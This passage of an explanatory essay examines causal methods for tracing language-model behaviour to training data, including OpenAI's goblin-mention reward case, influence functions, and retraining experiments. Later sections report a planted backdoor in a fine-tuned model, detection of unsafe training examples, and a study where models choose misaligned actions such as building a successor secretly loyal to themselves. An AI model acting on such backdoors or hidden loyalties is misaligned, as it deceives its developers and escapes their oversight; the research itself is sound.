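Critics also object that the E-value only restates the ratio, and for large ratios it is close to twice the ratio. Researchers cannot use it to determine whether a confounder of the required strength exists. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse it, but point out that the usual alternative may be no analysis at all. In a sample of 69 papers from journals that had published E-values, 52 apparently did not discuss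 unmeasured confounding. For a question about prompts, a model developer can do better by giving the same model the same user messages with and without the Nerdy prompt.

### A ratio for the prompt and a claim about the reward

The ratio of 78 compares responses written with the Nerdy prompt to responses written without it, whereas OpenAI's claim compares training with a certain reward to training without it. A model that had never received the reward might also mention goblins far more often when told to be playful. The E-value therefore does not measure the strength of the evidence for the training claim.

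OpenAI argued that if the goblins simply reflected a broad internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly. Their uneven spread is some evidence against a trend acting alone. However, the model could have learned to mention goblins from recent web text and done so mainly when prompted to be playful, which would produce the same pattern.

The fall in mentions after OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026 has the same limitation. If the users who lost the personality began to see goblins mentioned at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would fall by about 66% without any change to the model's weights. In terms of Hill's viewpoints, the retirement was close to an experiment on the prompt.

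OpenAI's audit of its rewards is more relevant to training. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words. Differences between tasks cannot explain this, because each comparison was within a single task.

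The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not show how much higher the scores were. At least 21 datasets are needed to produce that figure, with 16 favoring creatures. If the reward had no tendency to favor or penalize creatures and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would favor creatures by chance about 1.3% of the time. Chance would be a more serious concern if the auditors had checked many rewards and picked out the most suspicious, but OpenAI already suspected its personality training before the audit.

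The outputs that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored the playfulness rather than the word. Researchers could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the output again. Either way, reinforcement learning makes highly scored outputs more likely, so the audit found a plausible way for the reward to have increased mentions of goblins. This finding doesn't establish how many of those mentions the reward caused.

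OpenAI also had to explain why the model mentioned creatures without the Nerdy prompt. It tracked these mentions during training in samples with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. For example, if mentions rise from 100 to 300 per 10,000 responses with the prompt and from 1 to 3 without it, both rates triple. The prompt cannot explain a rise in samples that lack it, so the rise in those samples is good evidence that training changed the model's general habits.

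OpenAI attributes the parallel rise to transfer, meaning the model learned the style under the Nerdy prompt, where the reward applied, and then used it elsewhere. This is plausible because the same weights produce both sets of responses. But another cause that affected all responses, such as a different reward or a batch of fine-tuning examples that often mentioned goblins, could also have raised both rates together.

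### What GPT-5.5 adds

GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even with Nerdy excluded from the comparison. The prompt in use cannot have caused that increase. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 began training before the company had traced the problem. It describes a feedback loop in which the reward favors playful outputs, some of which mention creatures, and developers reuse model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, making the next model more likely to mention creatures. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin".

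The further rise strengthens the case that something in training was responsible, but it makes the reward's role harder to isolate. If the feedback loop is real, the reward may have started the habit while the fine-tuning data kept it going, so removing the reward alone might not end it. Otherwise, the fine-tuning data may have contained creatures for an unrelated reason.

OpenAI responded by removing the reward and filtering examples with creature words out of its training data. This was a sensible fix, but because it combined two changes, a later fall in goblin mentions could not show which one was responsible. A direct test of the post's main claim would compare models trained from the same checkpoint on otherwise identical data, with and without the Nerdy reward, and then tested without the Nerdy prompt. Each version would need several runs. Training further versions with and without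 the filtered examples would separate the effect of the reward from that of the data. The post does not report the direct test, and without it the reward is the most likely cause, but the size of its contribution is unknown.

### Selecting a property and imposing it

A researcher who cannot retrain OpenAI's models might instead check whether, across many existing models, those trained on more creature words mention creatures more often. But datasets with many creature words probably differ from other datasets in many other ways. They may contain more fiction, jokes or model-written text.

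*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* shows that observation alone can be badly misleading. In one experiment, the researchers created 952 random automata with 50 states and 10 symbols each, trained small language models on their output, and measured how far the models' predictions about a chosen symbol were from the correct probabilities. When the researchers didn't control how often the symbol occurred, error first rose as the symbol became more common, peaked at around 250 occurrences, and then fell. For 97 of the automata, they also controlled the sampling so that each dataset contained a set number of occurrences. Error then fell as that number increased, as one would expect if more examples help a model learn.

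The two results differ because automata that rarely produce the symbol also tend to be easier to learn. Imagine that half of all automata are simple and half are complex, with these errors:

| Automaton | Error at 100 occurrences | Error at 300 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Complex | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Going from 100 to 300 occurrences halves the error for both kinds of automata, from 1.0 to 0.5 for simple ones and from 4.0 to 2.0 for complex ones. But suppose that 90% of the datasets that happen to have 100 occurrences come from simple automata, and 90% of those that happen to have 300 come from complex ones. The average error is then 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.3 at 100 occurrences and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.85 at 300, so more occurrences appear to increase the error. If the researcher instead sets each count for an equal mix of simple and complex automata, the average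 error falls from 2.5 to 1.25.

Imposing one property may change others. For instance, strings with more occurrences of a symbol may also be longer. Natural language is also harder to control than the output of an automaton, because nobody can count a property like "playfulness" exactly. The experiment gives reason for caution about surveys of datasets, but it doesn't estimate how wrong a particular survey is.

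### Adjusting for known confounders

If researchers can measure how the data differ, they can try to adjust for the differences. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) did this in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* for models that fill in a missing word, such as the birthplace in "Barack Obama was born in ___". They suspected that models often just choose the place that appears most frequently alongside Obama in the training text, whatever the rest of the sentence says.

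They drew a causal diagram of how facts, text, word counts and predictions affect one another, and used it to choose what to adjust for. The adjustment formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

where the sum runs over the values of z, the confounders. In words, the researcher compares cases that have the same z and then averages the results according to how common each z is. For the effect of being a subject's most frequent companion, z was the number of sentences in which the pair appeared, grouped into five ranges. The web browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256, so the two pairs are in the same range. The test prompts included sentences such as "Safari was sold to ___", for which the most frequent companion is probably the wrong answer.

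For BERT-base, an early language model from Google, the estimated effect was 18.5 percentage points. Being the word that appeared most often with the *phrase* had an effect of 12.4 points, and having the exact sentence in the training text had an effect of only about 3 points.

These estimates are causal only if the diagram includes every confounder. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption "strong and untestable" and leave a sensitivity analysis to future work. The adjustment is also coarse. Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042, but both pairs fall in the top range. The estimate may therefore mix the effect of ranking first with the effect of appearing about ten times as often.

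### Natural experiments in training

In a natural experiment, something close to chance determines which cases are exposed to the suspected cause, although no researcher arranged it. Training offers some good examples. Developers usually shuffle their data, so whether a model trains on a given text early or late depends on chance.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used this to measure memorization. They estimated how much training on a group of texts at one point changes the model's ability to predict those texts at a later checkpoint. They measured this ability by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text. The effect is hard to isolate because a model gets better at predicting almost all text as it trains, including text it has never processed.

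Their solution was difference-in-differences, a method from economics that subtracts the change in an unexposed group from the change in an exposed one:

effect = (trained texts after − trained texts before) − (held-out texts after − held-out texts before)

Here "before" means the last checkpoint before the model trains on the texts, and held-out texts are ones the developers kept out of training. In an invented example, the average log-likelihood of the trained texts rises from −4,100 to −4,060, while that of the held-out texts rises from −4,150 to −4,125. The estimated effect is 40 − 25 = 15. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give 65, but 50 of that difference already existed at the earlier checkpoint.

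The main identification assumption is *parallel trends*, which means that if the model had not trained on the trained texts, its predictions of them would have improved by the same amount as its predictions of the held-out texts. The two groups may start at different levels, as they do in the example. This is useful because developers often remove duplicates from training data but not from held-out data, which can make one group easier to predict. The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Shuffling makes parallel trends plausible, but the assumption would fail if, for example, the held-out set contained copies of training texts. Training would then improve predictions for both groups, and the estimate would be too low.

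Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Pythia's developers had published the order of the training data and regular checkpoints, so the researchers didn't have to train any models. They sampled 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones and evaluated the models on them at 96 checkpoints. The immediate effect of training on a text was larger early in training, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was higher. Larger models memorized more and retained it longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorization. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many groups of texts was no longer statistically detectable, and the models remembered the most recent texts best.

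These estimates apply to the particular models that Pythia's developers trained, whereas retraining many models would estimate an average over runs. They also apply to groups of texts, not single documents.

The same design would be difficult to use on the goblins. A researcher could treat samples with the Nerdy prompt as exposed to the reward and samples without it as unexposed, then subtract one group's proportional rise from the other's. The two rises were nearly equal, so the estimated effect would be close to zero. But if OpenAI is right about transfer, the reward also affected the samples without the prompt, and the subtraction would remove the effect being studied. The subtraction is harmless in the memorization study because the researchers weren't trying to measure general learning, but a study of flattery or frequent mentions of goblins would need to measure the general habit.

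An arbitrary cutoff can also create a natural experiment. Before training a model, developers commonly build its vocabulary by adding one token at a time until it reaches a fixed size, such as 32,000. The last tokens added should be much like the first ones left out. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) compared the two groups to estimate how including a token in the vocabulary changes the probability that a model gives to the same string of characters.

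This method, regression discontinuity, assumes that without the cutoff the probabilities would change smoothly along the ranking, so any jump at the cutoff is due to inclusion. In a model with 57 million parameters, the jump was 2.88 units of log-probability, which makes the characters roughly 17 times as likely. In a model with 850 million parameters, it was about 1 unit, or 2.7 times as likely. The estimate was unstable when the researchers used fewer than 500 tokens around the cutoff, but stabilized with at least 1,000 on each side. It strictly applies only to tokens near the cutoff, though the trend on either side was almost flat.

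Developers create similar cutoffs in training data when they keep only documents above some quality score. Researchers could compare documents just above and just below the cutoff to see how well the model has memorized each group. They could not compare the two groups' effects on flattery, because a single model trained on all the documents above the cutoff has only one rate of flattery.

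## What does a training data attribution score show?

A training data attribution score estimates the result of retraining a model without a particular training example. A developer who wants to know which of a million examples made a model flatter its users would need a million training runs to test the removal of each one. A natural experiment usually isn't available either, because it depends on a convenient feature of the training process, such as a shuffle or a cutoff. Most attribution methods calculate the score from an existing model, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes their aim as predicting the counterfactual without retraining.

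### Deriving the influence function

The best-known score is the influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it from robust statistics, the study of how far a few observations can distort an estimate.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimize the average loss, where the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts an example z. With n examples, the average is

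J(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zⱼ, θ)

If one example, zᵢ, is given a little extra weight ε, training minimizes J(θ) + ε L(zᵢ, θ). Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's term in J(θ), which amounts to removing the example from the training data.

The next step is to work out how the best parameters respond. At a minimum, the slope is zero in every direction, so

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0

where the gradient ∇ lists the slope with respect to each parameter. When ε changes, θ must change too, to keep this equation true. Differentiating with respect to ε, starting from ε = 0, gives

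H · dθ/dε + ∇L(zᵢ, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. The extra weight shifts the parameters a lot in flat directions but very little in sharply curved ones, where a small move greatly raises the loss on the other examples.

Finally, let f(θ) be the behavior. Multiplying the parameter response by the behavior's gradient gives

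influence of zᵢ on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ, θ)

A positive influence means that giving the example more weight increases the behavior, so removing it should reduce the behavior by about influence/n. Some papers reverse the sign.

A one-parameter model shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss on each is ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their average, 4, and H is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so its influence on θ is 6, and the formula predicts that removing it will change θ by −6/5 = −1.2. The average of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true change is −1.5. The formula underestimates the change because it treats removing an example as a tiny change in its weight. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be 0.1%.

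The effect of removing a group of examples is harder to predict. The example 4 has zero influence because it equals the average, so the scores predict that removing both 4 and 10 will change θ by −1.2, the same as removing 10 alone. The true change is −2. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group can move the parameters too far for this kind of approximation. In that paper, adding a second-order term brought the estimates for linear models closer to the true effects.

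### Further approximations in language models

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single lowest point. Large networks rarely have one, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains that the Hessian may then have no inverse. Researchers usually replace it with a similar matrix that cannot have negative curvature and add a small constant, called damping, so that an inverse exists.

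This remedy changes what the formula measures. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) showed that the damped formula describes what would happen if someone adjusted the finished model to do better or worse on one example, with a penalty for changing its weights or its other outputs. This quantity is called the proximal Bregman response function, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the formula computes it exactly and does not approximate retraining. The score therefore doesn't show a developer what retraining from scratch would do.

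The Hessian is also enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. K-FAC approximates each layer's part of it using two much smaller matrices, and EK-FAC refines that approximation. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection. Gradient similarity ignores curvature. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found that treating the network as linear causes substantial error but still distinguishes highly influential examples from uninfluential ones, while compressing the gradients too much can make even that distinction impossible. Its proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples.

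Computing the score also requires a gradient of the behavior measure. A flattery rate has none, because a judge counts each reply as either flattering or not. Researchers instead use a smooth measure, such as the average log-likelihood of some sample flattering replies.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the error of a different family of methods, which follow the recorded steps of a training run and so do not assume that it reached a minimum. To measure an example's true effect, they left it out of the one step that had used it and repeated the rest of the run. They then compared the rankings of the scores and the true effects using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Their best method reached 0.73 to 0.84 for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 0.28 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B,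 a newer model from Meta, and did best at low learning rates. An existing method reached only 0.37 to 0.48 for GPT-2 and 0.16 to 0.33 for Llama, because its formula assumed a simpler optimizer (the rule for updating weights) than the one that had trained the models.

### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Another approach avoids calculus by training many models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, define a datamodel as a function that predicts a trained model's output on one input, given only a list of the examples in its training set. The simplest kind is linear:

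predicted output = w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the examples included

To fit the weights, researchers train models on random subsets of the data and regress each model's output on which examples were in its subset. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, *Datamodels* reports a near-perfect match between the regression's predictions for new subsets and the average output of 100 models trained on each one.

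The subsets are chosen at random, so the weights come from a randomized experiment. Each weight estimates an example's average effect across those subsets, which can differ from the effect of removing it from the full data. Suppose the data contains two copies of a document, and either copy is enough to produce a behavior. Removing one copy from the full data changes nothing. But in random halves of the data, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each copy gets a weight of about half the effect of removing both.

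A linear datamodel needs too many training runs to be practical for a large language model, but the same idea can be used to test attribution scores that need less compute. *TRAK* (2023) introduced such a test, the linear datamodeling score. As the software library *dattri* (2024) defines it, researchers choose random subsets of the training data, train a model on each, and add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is Spearman's correlation between these totals and the outputs of the retrained models. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes it for GPT-2 using 100 subsets, each containing half of a collection of Wikipedia text.

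A high result shows that the scores predict the effects of real changes to the data, but only changes of the kind tested. Because the correlation uses ranks, totals that predict changes of 1, 2 and 3 points get a perfect correlation even if the true changes are 1, 2 and 30. The test also assumes that influences roughly add up, as *RL-IF* (2026) notes. And a random half of the data contains about half of the customer-service conversations, so a high result is little evidence that the scores predict the effect of removing all of them. *TRAK* found that image-model scores that predicted well for random halves of the data also predicted well for random three-quarters. This is some evidence that the scores hold up for subsets of a different size, but not for subsets with a different makeup.

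### Three choices that define influence

The methods so far differ in more than accuracy. In a framework published in September 2026, Li and colleagues argue that "influence" has no fixed meaning until a researcher specifies the behavior measured, the intervention on the data, and the counterfactual training process, meaning the procedure that turns the changed data into a changed model. They list the usual choices for each method, where the query is the prompt and reply to be explained:

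| Method | Behavior | Intervention | Training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One training step |
| Trajectory-based | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Effects added up over training |
| Influence function | Loss on the query | Give it infinitesimally more weight | Local re-optimization |
| Leave-one-out | Behavior on the query | Remove the example | Retraining |

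Two attribution methods may disagree because they estimate different quantities (specification mismatch) or because at least one estimates its own quantity inaccurately (approximation error). Better calculation reduces only approximation error.

An invented example shows a mismatch with no approximation error. Suppose a model can reply to a prompt in three ways, and the developer actually retrains it without document A and then without document B:

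| Training data | Flattering reply | Blunt reply | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Without A | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Without B | 38% | 42% | 20% |

If the behavior is the probability of flattery, A has more influence, because removing A lowers that probability by 4 points and removing B lowers it by 2. If the behavior is the flattering reply's lead over the most likely alternative, B has more influence, because the lead falls from 5 points to 4 without A and to −4 without B. When the software always picks the most likely reply, only removing B stops the flattery.

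Li and colleagues measured such disagreements on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used logistic regression, a simple model with a single best solution, so they could calculate the competing quantities accurately. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of examples ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Without ties, a τ of 0.408 means the two rankings agree on about 70% of pairs.

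| Comparison | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 87% |
| Loss and raw score of the answer | 0.408 | 70% |
| Removal and very slight upweighting | 0.980 | 99% |
| Removal and heavier upweighting | 0.771 | 89% |
| One training step and five steps | 0.957 | 98% |
| One training step and the inverse-Hessian response | 0.043 | 52% |

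The hard margin, used in the invented example, is the answer's lead over its strongest rival, while the soft margin compares the answer with all its rivals together. The last row compares gradient similarity and influence functions, which correspond to those two training processes. Their rankings agree only slightly more often than chance.

With the specification held fixed to isolate approximation error, the inverse-Hessian score matched true re-optimization well when the extra weight was tiny, but less well as the weight grew. In a small neural network, removal and upweighting gave nearly unrelated rankings (τ of −0.052 and 0.060), so their close agreement in logistic regression may not carry over to language models.

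### Do high scores find the relevant data?

A training example can get a high score because it shares a feature with the query other than the one being studied. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested this in *Under the Influence* (November 2026), using small GPT-2-type models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model with sentences that had a chosen property, such as a particular grammatical construction, and one without them, and kept the test items that only the first model got right. They then checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences for each item had the property.

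In the largest model trained on general text, up to 86% did for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". For facts, such as the capital of Poland, the figure was at most 35%. BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, found reflexives perfectly. It did about as well as the best attribution method on the word order of questions and worse on everything else.

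A training sentence without the property may still cause the behavior. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could teach a model which pronouns go with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues describe separate work by Dai and colleagues on 15 grammatical constructions. In that work, removing the highest-scoring sentences of this indirect kind lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. The evidence is less clear for facts. When the model had trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. The study used a single random seed, so some of these figures may reflect chance.

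In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on fictitious facts, such as a function that always returns a certain value, so there was no doubt about where the model had learned them. They then measured what share of the documents teaching a fact each attribution method ranked at the top. When the number of documents per fact rose from one to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%.

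Some of that decline may be correct, because an accurate leave-one-out score would be close to zero for each of 50 interchangeable documents. But poor estimation was also to blame. The usual loss has a gradient that shrinks as the model becomes more confident:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. If the model has learned a fact so well that it predicts the key word with 99% probability, that word counts for a hundredth as much as it would under the log-odds. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and used only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. For six methods, the share of relevant documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

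*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, July 2025) is a benchmark that tests attribution methods on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three. The unsafe-example test hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and scored each method's ranking on a scale where 1 means that every unsafe example came first. With the small model Pythia-1B, the gradient method LESS scored 0.704, but only 0.515 when the harmless data also included polite refusals of toxic requests. The score for WildGuard, a language model trained to recognize harmful content, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods had apparently picked out conversations about toxic subjects, including ones that probably made the model safer.

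### Removing or rewriting the suspects

Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the 30 examples that each method ranked highest. When trained with the unsafe data included, Llama 3.1-8B gave replies with the worst harm rating to 40.7% of one set of toxic prompts. Removing LESS's top 30 examples lowered this to 22.7%, and removing WildGuard's top 30 lowered it to 27.3%.

These results are doubtful because a model trained on none of the unsafe data gave such replies 32.0% of the time, and removing 30 examples should not work better than removing all 97 unsafe ones. On another set of prompts, removing the examples chosen by a simple similarity measure *raised* the rate from 60.0% to 74.0%. The rates are averages over five rounds of replies, which does not even out differences between training runs, so chance in training could explain much of the apparent benefit.

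A high score might mean that an example states the fact in question or that removing it would make the model less accurate, and their tests on facts separate the two. On an older set of factual statements, BM25 ranked 87% of the supporting statements for a query in its top 50, while LESS ranked only 4% there. Yet when the researchers removed each method's top ten examples and retrained Llama 3.1-8B, the model still got 39.3% of the facts right after the BM25 removals and only 29.3% after the LESS removals. The examples that state a fact are thus not necessarily the ones whose removal lowers accuracy most. LESS may have found examples from which the model learned how to answer this type of question, so removing them would hurt its performance on facts in general.

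In a second test, they trained models on false statements, for example that an Italian cheese came from Canada, and selected the prompts that produced the false answer every time. They then removed the top ten examples for each subject and retrained Llama 3.1-8B. False answers fell to 1% when the examples were ranked by gradient similarity and to 27% when they were ranked by BM25. The difference between the methods is more informative than the size of either drop, because prompts that always produced the false answer in one training run would probably produce it less often in the next, even if nothing were removed. A comparison with random removals would have measured this effect.

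In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues did include random controls. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that should most strengthen or weaken abstention, and took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They then retrained the models after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses, keeping the data in the same order each time.

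Deletion and doubling correspond most closely to what an influence function estimates, but their effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went the wrong way. Varying the weight produced no consistent dose-response pattern. Rewriting the responses as abstentions worked much better. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
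|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

A similar contrast appeared for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The original model scored 0.841 for safety on one benchmark. Changing the weight of examples had the opposite effect to what their attribution scores predicted. Doubling the weight of supposedly harmful examples raised the safety score slightly, to 0.863, and doubling the weight of supposedly helpful ones lowered it to 0.816. Rewriting the helpful examples to comply with harmful requests lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples.

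Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores find examples with "leverage" that reweighting fails to reveal. The random controls support this, but having leverage is different from having caused the original behavior. Rewriting adds new training data, so if a developer replaced the compliments in the customer-service conversations with insults, the model would probably become less flattering even if the compliments had never had any effect. The rewriting test shows that the scores found good places to teach abstention. Deletion is the more relevant test of whether the original responses had taught it, and it gave little evidence that they had. That weak result doesn't rule out the examples as a cause, since other data may have taught the same thing.

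### When a score supports a causal claim

A high attribution score, by itself, identifies a candidate for a retraining experiment. This is useful because it can reduce a million candidates to a few hundred. The score comes from one trained model, so treating it as the effect of an intervention requires identification assumptions: that the specification matches the developer's question, that the approximations are accurate enough, and, for a group of examples, that the influences roughly add up. Researchers can test these assumptions by removing some of the examples, retraining, and checking whether the predictions hold, unlike the assumption that a survey has measured every confounder.

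Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which contained a planted backdoor, a combination of phrases paired with a wrong answer. The model then gave the planted answer to 80.9% of test questions containing both phrases. They scored the training data with TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, and measured the behavior by the raw score of the planted answer. Of the 500 highest-ranked examples, 84% were poisoned. Retraining without those 500 cut the backdoor's success rate to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% from removing all the poisoned examples. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed.

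The retraining, rather than the scores, supports a causal claim about the group. When the behavior was measured as the loss on the whole response, only 50% of the top 500 examples were poisoned. GradSim, TRAK and LESS found few poisoned examples under any of the behavior measures, and removing the examples they ranked highest left the backdoor nearly intact. Nobody could have told from the scores alone which method to trust. The planted cause was also unusually concentrated, whereas a habit like flattery may come from thousands of examples that each contribute a little.

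Once scores have passed such a test, they can replace some further experiments. Suppose a developer retrains a model without several random batches of customer-service conversations, using a few seeds for each batch, and the scores correctly predict how much flattery falls each time. The developer could then reasonably use the scores to estimate the effect of removing another batch of similar size from the same model's data. Using them to estimate the effect of removing every conversation, or using them for a larger model, would require a new test.

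## Does changing the data and retraining settle the question?

In a retraining experiment, researchers train models on altered data and compare their behavior. The researchers decide which model gets which data, so developers' habits can't confound the comparison the way they can in a survey of released models. How much the result shows about a suspected cause depends on what the researchers changed.

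Researchers can remove the suspected cause, add more of it, or add a remedy. In the invented flattery case, they might train without the customer-service conversations, train on twice as many, or add new conversations in which an assistant honestly criticizes bad work.

Removing the conversations directly tests whether they contributed to the original model's flattery. Adding more of them tests whether such conversations can increase flattery, but an effect at twice the amount does not guarantee one at the original amount. Training on honest criticism would probably reduce flattery even if it came from pretraining text or a reward, so a reduction would not identify the cause.

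### A procedure for altering data

Nadkarni and colleagues turn removal and addition into a general procedure. Researchers first select test questions on which a model shows the behavior. They then look for documents they suspect of causing it, using a word search, a retrieval formula or perhaps attribution scores. Finally, they change those documents and repeat the stretch of training that included them, starting from the checkpoint just before it.

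The researchers tried this on OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers published the training data and checkpoints. One behavior was answering factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and the suspected documents were those that mentioned both Paris and France. The researchers removed the suspected cause by swapping these documents for unrelated ones from the next stretch of training, and added more of it by moving matching documents from that stretch into the earlier one.

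The unrelated documents are placebo data, which resembles the suspected documents in amount and format but lacks the content suspected of causing the behavior. If the researchers had deleted the suspected documents without replacing them, the model would also have trained on less text, which alone might have lowered its accuracy.

Removing the paired mentions lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, and adding them raised it. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the removal had not made the model worse overall. Even after the removal, accuracy was 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. The paired mentions were therefore a contributing cause, but the models must also have learned from something else, perhaps earlier documents. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* member of a pair, such as Paris or France, stopped the learning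 completely. But this changed 17% to 44% of the data, compared with at most 5% for the paired mentions, so it is weaker evidence about which documents mattered.

The researchers trained three to five models per condition because even repeating the same stretch of training on the same data gave different results. They attribute this to how the work is spread across many chips.

These repeats also measure the kind of selection effect that could have inflated Jiao and colleagues' results for false answers. In one study, researchers selected exam-style science questions that the original 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly, so its score on them was 100%. When they repeated the training with unchanged data, the average score was 78.0%. Replacing the documents that a search formula ranked as most relevant lowered it to 65.3%. Comparing that score with the original model's would have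 shown a fall of about 35 points. But 22 of those points appear even with unchanged data, so the estimated effect of replacing the documents is about 13 points.

### Does text about AI make models misbehave?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used removal, addition and a remedy to study a much broader behavior. Web text contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and the paper tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to act that way itself. It calls this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment," where misalignment means that an AI system does not behave as its developers intend.

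They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality or longer text in a stage called midtraining. They then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. For example, a model designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

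Other language models wrote mock news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents in which AI systems faced similar choices. The AI chose the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. Each set made up about 1% of one model's training data. All the documents were based on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and podcasts. The researchers held out the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, to test whether any effect would generalize.

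The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training:

| Training data | Type of experiment | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | Removal | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | Addition | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | Remedy | 9% | 6% |

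The remedy had the largest effect, lowering the rate from 45% to 9%. This may be useful to developers, but it does not show that web text about AI caused the 45% rate. The removal is the relevant test of that claim, and it lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the held-out ones. The addition raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and had no effect on the held-out ones.

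The two sets of added documents also serve as controls for each other, since they had the same formats, similar scenarios and about the same length. The models trained on them differ by 42 points on the article questions and 34 on the held-out ones. Adding more text about AI can't alone explain these gaps, so what the documents said about AI behavior must have mattered.

The remedy may have worked partly because its documents closely resembled the test. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues instead added fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion. These stories were much less effective.

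### How many times did they train each model?

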